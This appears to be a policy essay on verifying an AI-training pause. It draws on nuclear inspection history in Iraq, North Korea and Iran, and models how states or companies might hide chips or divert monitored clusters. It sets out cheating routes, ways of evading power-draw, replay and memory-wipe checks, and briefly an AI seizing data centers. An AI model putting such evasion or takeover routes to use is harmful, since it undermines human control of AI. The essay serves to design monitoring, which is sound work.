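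According to Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraq planned to wait until after the inspectors' routine visit in November 1990 before taking the fuel. The inspectors found no breach on that visit. The leadership wanted a bomb within six months of the August order, before the next regular visit. But the work fell months behind, and the bombing of Tuwaitha in January 1991 destroyed the equipment for processing the fuel. IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996) estimates that, if the technical steps had succeeded, Iraq could have had enough HEU for one small device by the end of 1991. On that slower schedule, a visit in the spring would have revealed the missing fuel months before Iraq had a weapon, if Iraq had let the inspectors in.

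When inspectors came back in May 1991, all the fuel was still there, although Iraqis had buried some of it in farmland to protect it from the bombing. Because none was missing, material accounting could not reveal the plan. The agency learned of it from Iraqi officials in August 1995, according to a letter to the United Nations from its director general, Hans Blix, attached to the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995).

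### North Korea in 1992

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. In its first report to the IAEA, on May 4, it declared a nearly finished reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and a small quantity of plutonium. It said it had separated the plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single run at the plant in 1990.

Inspectors could test that story because plutonium carries a kind of clock. Reprocessing removes other elements from the plutonium, including americium. One isotope, plutonium-241, then decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years, so the time since separation is

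age in years = 20.6 × ln(1 + americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241)

where both amounts are numbers of atoms. Five americium atoms for every hundred remaining atoms of plutonium-241 mean that the separation took place about a year ago, and sixteen mean about three years. The samples contained differing amounts of americium, from which the agency concluded that North Korea had reprocessed fuel at least three times, in 1989, 1990 and 1991, according to IPPNW (2023), a physicians' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons.

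The waste also contradicted the declaration, because its isotopes did not match those of the declared plutonium. Blix compared the two to gloves from different pairs (IAEA, 1993). There had to be other waste that matched the plutonium, and other plutonium that matched the waste. Inspectors could not tell from the samples whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

Finding the waste looked more promising than finding the plutonium, because a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, while separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste. Satellite images showed two places at Yongbyon where North Korea might have stored the waste. One was a building whose lower floor was no longer visible behind landscaping, and the other was a site that workers had covered with earth and planted with trees.

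The first discrepancies appeared in July 1992, two months after the declaration and about three years after the earliest suspected run. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of the two sites. North Korea refused, calling them military, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. On April 1 the agency's board found it in non-compliance. Almost thirty years later, the agency still could not confirm that North Korea's declarations were correct and complete (IAEA 2022).

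North Korea separated most of its plutonium at a plant the inspectors already knew about, after expelling them in December 2002. By then it was also developing a second source of weapons material. According to Congressional Research Service (2013), intelligence pointed to a uranium enrichment program, which North Korea acknowledged in 2009.

### The 1997 Additional Protocol

Safeguards agreements had always covered all the nuclear material in a state, but in practice inspectors concentrated on declared plants. They were far better at checking whether a declaration was correct than whether it was complete. In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2 to close that gap, and this reform led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997.

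A state that accepts the protocol has to report much more, including its uranium mines, its research on producing nuclear fuel, and its exports of specialized equipment. Inspectors can visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples there. While inspecting a nuclear site, they can ask to see any other building on it within two hours. In Iraq, that would have given them access to the other three-quarters of Tuwaitha.

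The protocol is voluntary, and the agency can give only much narrower assurances about countries without it. According to Hiroshima for Peace, the agency concluded that all nuclear material in 72 countries remained in peaceful use in 2021. It was still looking into possible undeclared activities in another 60. For 45 countries without a protocol in force, it concluded only that the material they had declared remained in peaceful use.

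### Iran

In August 2002, an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors had by then been visiting Iran's declared sites for decades. Building the plant in secret was not clearly a breach, because the rules that then applied to Iran required notice of a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

More damaging evidence came from the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. Iran delayed sampling there for months and renovated the building in the meantime, but in August 2003 the IAEA still found particles of low- and high-enriched uranium that did not match Iran's declared material. Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium at Kalaye and that its centrifuge program dated from 1985. Inspectors later traced much of the high-enriched uranium to contaminated second-hand parts from Pakistan, so the particles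 that exposed the undeclared program could easily have misled them about what Iran had produced.

In a National Intelligence Estimate of November 2007, American intelligence agencies judged "with moderate confidence" that if Iran decided to enrich uranium for a weapon, it would probably use covert facilities rather than its declared sites. Inspectors were by then measuring what went into and came out of the declared plant at Natanz, so using it would have carried a high risk of early discovery.

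Iran was building another secret plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. It told the agency about it on September 21, 2009, four days before the American, British and French leaders announced that they knew of it. Construction had begun two or three years earlier, but the plant had not yet enriched any uranium. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power station but enough to enrich uranium for roughly one bomb a year.

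Yet Iran came closest to having bomb material through its declared plants. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors knew the amount because material accounting had worked. After Israel and the United States bombed the plants that month, inspectors lost access and could no longer verify where the stock was. The 2007 judgment was right about a secret plant, but it did not cover the possibility that Iran might build up a stock under inspection and then move it out of sight.

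### What the record leaves out

| Activity | Began | Came to light | Delay | First exposed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment program | 1981 | 1991 | About 10 years | Postwar inspections and intelligence |
| Iraq's plan to take reactor fuel | August 1990 | August 1995 | 5 years | Iraqi officials |
| North Korea's undeclared reprocessing | 1989 | July 1992 | About 3 years | Samples of declared material |
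| Iran's centrifuge program | 1985 | 2002–2003 | 17 to 18 years | Exiles, then samples |
| Iran's plant at Fordow | 2006 or 2007 | September 2009 | 2 to 3 years | Western intelligence |

These delays are a poor basis for estimating the yearly chance of discovering a hidden AI cluster, because the table contains only discovered activities. Suppose every secret program runs for five years and has a 10 percent chance of discovery each year. Inspectors would find 41 percent of the programs, in year 2.8 on average. Someone who knew only about those cases might estimate the yearly chance at 36 percent, more than three times its true value.

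The same problem affects the comparison between routes. The record contains few attempts to take declared material, perhaps because safeguards deterred them or because nobody noticed them. Iraq's crash program might not be on the list if Iraq had not disclosed it in 1995. FAS stresses that finding "no indication" of a banned activity does not prove that none exists.

### How far the comparison with AI chips goes

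Chips, like fuel assemblies, are easier to count than plutonium in a reprocessing plant. But a count would not reveal a secret training run, because every chip would still be in its rack afterward. A better nuclear parallel is Iran's Fordow enrichment plant, where inspectors on an unannounced visit in January 2023 found two groups of declared centrifuges connected differently from how Iran had described them to the agency. Samples contained uranium particles enriched to 83.7 percent, which Iran blamed on an unintended fluctuation.

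An AI inspector would have no such particles to collect. Particles at Kalaye revealed its past use even after a renovation. An empty data hall shows at most that something there once used a lot of power. Chips also have no equivalent of the radioactive decay that let inspectors date North Korea's plutonium. Inspectors can compare an operator's statements with job logs, hashes and saved copies of a model, but only if the agreement already required the operator to keep them when the suspicious job ran.

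A state can also misuse a permitted cluster much faster than it can misuse nuclear material. Turning nuclear material into weapon parts takes days to months, so inspectors can schedule their visits accordingly, but a cluster can switch from inference to training within hours. If the 81,000 H100s in the earlier example could train at full speed, they could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, in under nine hours. Even daily visits could miss that run, so inspectors would need continuous records. A run the size of Grok 4's would take the same cluster 180 days, so ordinary inspections would have time to catch it.

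The nuclear practice of treating refused access as a breach in itself carries over well to AI. The agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance on that basis, although nobody had located the missing plutonium. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could likewise define a refusal to cooperate as a violation. Governments could then respond before inspectors had proved that a secret training run took place.

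The nuclear record probably makes hidden AI sites look easier to detect than they would be. Iraq spent almost a decade developing enrichment machines and still had virtually no highly enriched uranium. Throughout that time, its purchases, buildings and staff could have exposed the program. A cheat who obtains finished chips skips most of that work and needs only a building, power and a few specialists.

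## Dividing inspection effort between the two routes

Existing proposals give inspectors little help in dividing their effort. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and find that they concentrate on controlling known clusters and pay less attention to finding hidden ones. They expect the success of verification to depend on hidden chips, but they don't conclude that most research should go into finding them, since progress there may be harder. Scher sorts 28 ways of checking restrictions on AI research into groups by target, such as covert projects or declared chips, and ranks them only within each group. The best division depends on who might cheat and how long the pause has lasted.

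### Three kinds of cheat

A company with its own cluster can start diverting it to covert training on the first day of a pause. Setting up a large hidden cluster would be much harder, because suppliers, banks and employees could all report the purchases. But almost any AI company could hide the 160 H100s that would break the MIRI draft's limit.

A state acting with its companies can use both routes. It can order operators to falsify their records, put chips on military bases and withhold electricity data. It can also start hiding chips before it signs an agreement, and it can turn inspectors away.

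A renter abroad needs no chips, building or repair staff of their own. If the rented cluster is declared, secret training on it counts as diversion, even if the provider doesn't know about it. But the renter depends on a company that keeps records and can end the contract. A renter might also look for an owner of undeclared chips, but inspectors could pose as customers to look for the same owners.

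### How the routes compare

| | Permitted cluster | Hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Hours or days, because the cluster is already running | Months or years, unless the site was ready before the pause |
| People who must know | Those who run the job and falsify its records | Those who buy the chips, set up the site and run the job; technicians may guess |
| Reversibility | The operator can stop the job and return to ordinary work | The chips remain a violation until the owner declares or destroys them |
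| Deniability | The operator can blame a fault or a customer | The owner can deny that a site exists, but will struggle to explain a large one |
| After discovery | The authorities can cut the power at once | Inspectors must get in before the chips leave, and other sites may remain |

Inspectors need to act sooner on misuse of permitted clusters than on hidden sites. An operator can divert a cluster for a few weeks and then stop, leaving only records as evidence. A hidden site usually remains for years, so inspectors who miss it this year may find it next year.

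The two routes differ most after discovery. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator can cut the power to every chip in a monitored facility from a single point. Speed matters because the 81,000 H100s in the earlier example could exceed the MIRI draft's limit in under nine hours. But cutting the power does not undo the training, and the operator may already have copied the model elsewhere.

Governments may also choose not to cut off a cluster. The think tank FDD (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department let companies keep operating, until further notice, controlled computing equipment they had bought without a license. A pause agreement should settle in advance who orders a shutdown and how quickly it must happen.

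### An example in three stages

Suppose a state's companies have declared 1.16 million H100-equivalents, as many as Chinese companies had at the end of 2025. The state has hidden another 200,000, or 1 percent of the world stock at that time. During the first weeks of the pause, only half of the hidden chips are running.

The state can divert half of the declared clusters' chips until inspectors can account for the clusters' work, but only 5 percent in a mature regime. Interconnect limits don't slow training in the first weeks, but they slow it by a factor of 10 in the first year and a factor of 100 later.

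The example also assumes a yearly chance of discovery for each route. It is 20 percent throughout for hidden chips, while for diversion it rises from 20 percent in the first weeks to 30 percent in the first year and 90 percent in the mature regime. These percentages are illustrative guesses. Dividing each route's training capacity by its yearly chance of discovery gives the capacity the state gains per percentage point of risk.

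| Stage | Route | Capacity in full-speed chips | Yearly chance of discovery | Full-speed chips per point of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weeks | Diversion | 580,000 | 20% | 29,000 |
| First weeks | Hidden chips | 100,000 | 20% | 5,000 |
| First year | Diversion | 58,000 | 30% | 1,900 |
| First year | Hidden chips | 200,000 | 20% | 10,000 |
| Mature regime | Diversion | 580 | 90% | 6 |
| Mature regime | Hidden chips | 200,000 | 20% | 10,000 |

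In the first weeks, diverting chips from permitted clusters yields almost six times as much training as hiding undeclared chips, for the same risk. In eight weeks, the 580,000 diverted chips could perform about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, slightly more than the highest published estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Any additional inspector should therefore go to a known cluster. Article VII of the MIRI draft lists several checks that could start early, including on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and declarations of each cluster's work.

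Governments could also unplug the fast cables between racks. Joshua Clymer estimates in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* that this would cut connection speeds from about 400 gigabytes a second to about 100 megabytes a second. By the estimates used earlier for a trillion-parameter model, ordinary training would then take about 1,000 times as long, but low-communication training would take only about twice as long. Because a covert developer could still train this way, inspectors who cannot yet check a large cluster should have its operator switch it off rather than just unplug the cables.

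To help find undeclared chips, a small team should immediately copy manufacturers' sales and shipping records, before anyone can alter them, and count the millions of chips still in warehouses or in transit. With 100 inspectors, a reasonable start would be to send 80 to known clusters and assign 20 to this work.

In the first year, interconnect limits make hidden chips about five times as productive as diverted ones for the same risk. But if the state uses reinforcement learning and 95 percent of the work is generating attempts, the same limits make training take only 1.45 times as long. The diverted chips then do as much work as 400,000 chips at full speed, or 13,300 per point of risk, and diversion is again the better route for the state. Since the state chooses the training method, inspectors should plan for this case.

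The better route for the state also depends on how many chips it has hidden. If it had hidden fewer than about 39,000 chips (0.2 percent of the world stock), diversion would be better in the first year even for pre-training. If it had hidden 600,000 chips (3 percent), the hidden route would be better for either kind of training, except in the first weeks, when diversion would still be better.

The next dollar in the first year should go toward a reliable way to check which model a cluster is running. If half of a fleet's recorded work is false, replaying five random jobs has a 97 percent chance of exposing it. That would make hidden chips the better route for a cheater, even for reinforcement learning. Replay can't find unrecorded jobs, but it can improve the checks that look for them. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers inspectors who rerun declared work on their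 own hardware to learn how much energy it should use. This cuts the paper's measure of how much covert work the power readings leave room for by about 70 percent, from 1.16 to 0.34. The calculation assumes that the inspectors' hardware uses almost the same energy as the operator's.

Plan A's monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare, so money spent before a pause is especially valuable. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes hardware testbeds, prize competitions and a fully verifiable data center. It also recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own ways of monitoring AI computing, which would help find hidden chips. Once replay works in real data centers, inspectors can start moving from checking known clusters to searching for hidden ones, perhaps until 40 of the 100 are searching.

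In the mature regime, additional inspection spending should go toward finding hidden chips. Ending all remaining diversion would remove the equivalent of only 580 full-speed chips, or about 9,700 if the state used reinforcement learning. Finding 5 percent of the hidden stock would remove 10,000. Even perfect monitoring of known clusters would not help find hidden chips. Cankaya and colleagues, for example, exclude undeclared computing from the scope of their network taps.

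Inspectors still have to keep checking known clusters, because diversion is unattractive only while the checks continue. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that Plan A's initial monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. Operators could pay for it, which would leave more of the inspectorate's budget for informants, interviews and visits to suspected hidden sites. About 60 of the 100 inspectors might then work on hidden chips.

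How urgent that search is depends on what the pause is meant to prevent. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a project using the 1.5 percent of chips left untracked would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If it had a 20 percent chance of being discovered each year, it would have an 11 percent chance of staying secret for ten years. But it could exceed the MIRI draft's limit within hours using the same chips. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals with a much higher limit, which would ban only training runs above 10^27 FLOP. A run of that size would take about five months on the 200,000 hidden chips and about four years on 20,000.

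By contrast, if a company had a declared fleet the size of OpenAI's but could hide only 1,000 chips, diversion would give it the equivalent of 87,000 full-speed chips in the first year. Even in the mature regime, diversion would give it 870, nearly as many as it could hide.

| Suspect | First weeks | First year | Mature regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Declared clusters | Declared clusters | Declared clusters and tips from employees |
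| State with its companies | Declared clusters and old sales records | Replay, then hidden sites | Hidden sites |
| Renter abroad | Providers' customer lists | Owners and payments behind large rentals | Rentals spread across providers, and owners of undeclared chips |

### When a cheat uses both routes

Hidden chips are more useful to a cheater when permitted inference clusters can secretly support them. The break-even slowdown doesn't account for this, because it treats the two routes as separate. Inspectors who suspect a large hidden stock therefore have another reason to improve checks at known clusters.

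Clymer considers any one of these safeguards sufficient to make secret training impractical with current algorithms:

- Inspectors account for more than 95 percent of the computation in permitted clusters.
- Operators wipe the clusters' memory every few minutes.
- Inspectors rerun outputs accurately enough to keep the unverified part below 0.01 percent.

Clymer guesses that developers would need at least a year to find algorithms that work around these safeguards, unless AI was greatly speeding up their research. When the analysis first appeared, Clymer knew of no prototype that met any of the thresholds and was unsure whether governments could introduce such checks quickly. In a later note, however, Clymer wrote that developing the measures at short notice was feasible and that some prototypes would probably exist within months. Clymer described rerunning outputs and a form of accounting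 based on memory use as "probably workable".

Replay currently looks like the most promising of the three. The prototypes Clymer reviewed left about 1 percent of output unverified, so they would have to improve a hundredfold, but Cankaya's exact replay could in principle leave almost nothing unverified. Memory wipes every few minutes look impractical because Amodo Design estimates that a single wipe would take 43 minutes. Accounting for 95 percent of the computation would also be difficult because honest inference leaves so much capacity idle.

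### Whether to keep a large permitted fleet

Inspectors' work also depends on how many chips a pause leaves running. Plan A would hold back software from about 2030 but let the permitted fleet keep growing. The world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Tom Davidson objects to this growth in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, comparing the new chips to firewood piled up inside a city while a fire burns outside the gates.

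Davidson worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve themselves. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make this process about five times faster. By that estimate, a breakdown of the agreement in 2033 would lead to an explosion 25 times faster than without Plan A, and a breakdown in 2040 to one about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could then take two weeks in 2033 or a single day in 2040. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to start one.

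The planners propose "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular permission messages from the other government. If one side cheated, the other could stop sending the messages and destroy the cheater's data centers.

Davidson doubts that this would work. Inspectors might need several days to detect a violation, which could be too long. The cheat could also use any delay to defend its data centers or copy its models elsewhere. Most of all, Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated and China responded as planned, both would lose their data centers and be left with the chips the agreement let them keep in "cold storage". China would go from having about half as much compute as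 the United States to a tenth. As a possible remedy, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centers without human approval. But inspections produce false alarms, and under such a system one could start an attack.

Davidson leans toward the opposite approach, which is to stop adding chips and let software improve slowly. If that turned out badly, governments could still add chips later, but they would find it very hard to destroy valuable chips they had already allowed. Davidson admits that better software would probably leak to covert projects, and that adding compute is probably a safer way to make AI more capable. With more compute, developers can use large models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones whose reasoning people can't follow.

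*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, makes similar points in its defense. But it also estimates about a 50 percent risk that the agreement breaks down or badly degrades within ten years, compared with about a 20 percent risk of a covert project overtaking it. Those estimates strengthen Davidson's objection, because a large fleet is most dangerous if the agreement collapses. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* challenges the projected speeds because a week-long experiment still takes a week however many chips are available. That makes a one-day explosion less plausible, but a much faster race remains a danger.

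Others would reduce the number of chips. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's release of Plan A, one commenter proposed destroying a large part of the existing chips, the factories that make them and the most advanced lithography machines. The commenter expected it to take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced models again, giving governments time to revive a failed agreement. Nate Soares of MIRI also favors a full shutdown. In remarks quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop.

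One of Plan A's authors replied that dismantling the industry might be as good as Plan A or better, but that hidden chips would then matter more. A covert project with 100,000 chips would have little strategic value alongside Plan A's large legal stock of chips, but could have a lot without it. The covert chips would equal 0.05 percent of Plan A's 2029 stock of 200 million H100-equivalents. They would equal half of all permitted chips after a 99 percent cut to the stock at the end of 2025.

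The commenter was less worried, and thought spies had a more than 70 percent chance of uncovering such a project and that most chips would fail after about five years. A large legal fleet could also help a covert project, because someone who secretly built a more capable AI under Plan A might use it to seize some of the legal data centers. That would be much harder if few existed. The commenter also thought that governments frightened enough to destroy their own chips wouldn't try to cheat. Another participant disagreed, arguing that each country would still gain power by secretly building a more capable AI than its rival.

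A smaller declared fleet makes diversion easier to control and hidden chips relatively more important. If the state in the example had to give up 90 percent of its declared chips, it would have 116,000 left, fewer than the 200,000 it had hidden. Inspectors would then have reason to concentrate on hidden sites much earlier. A growing fleet makes checks at known clusters harder, because the same covert run takes up a smaller share of the fleet.

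Davidson's argument for keeping options open is strongest early in a pause, when nobody knows how well the checks work. Governments could stop adding chips until replay had worked in full-size data centers and test teams had measured how often inspectors find hidden sites. This freeze would delay the safety benefits that Plan A predicts from more compute, but governments could lift it if the checks proved reliable.
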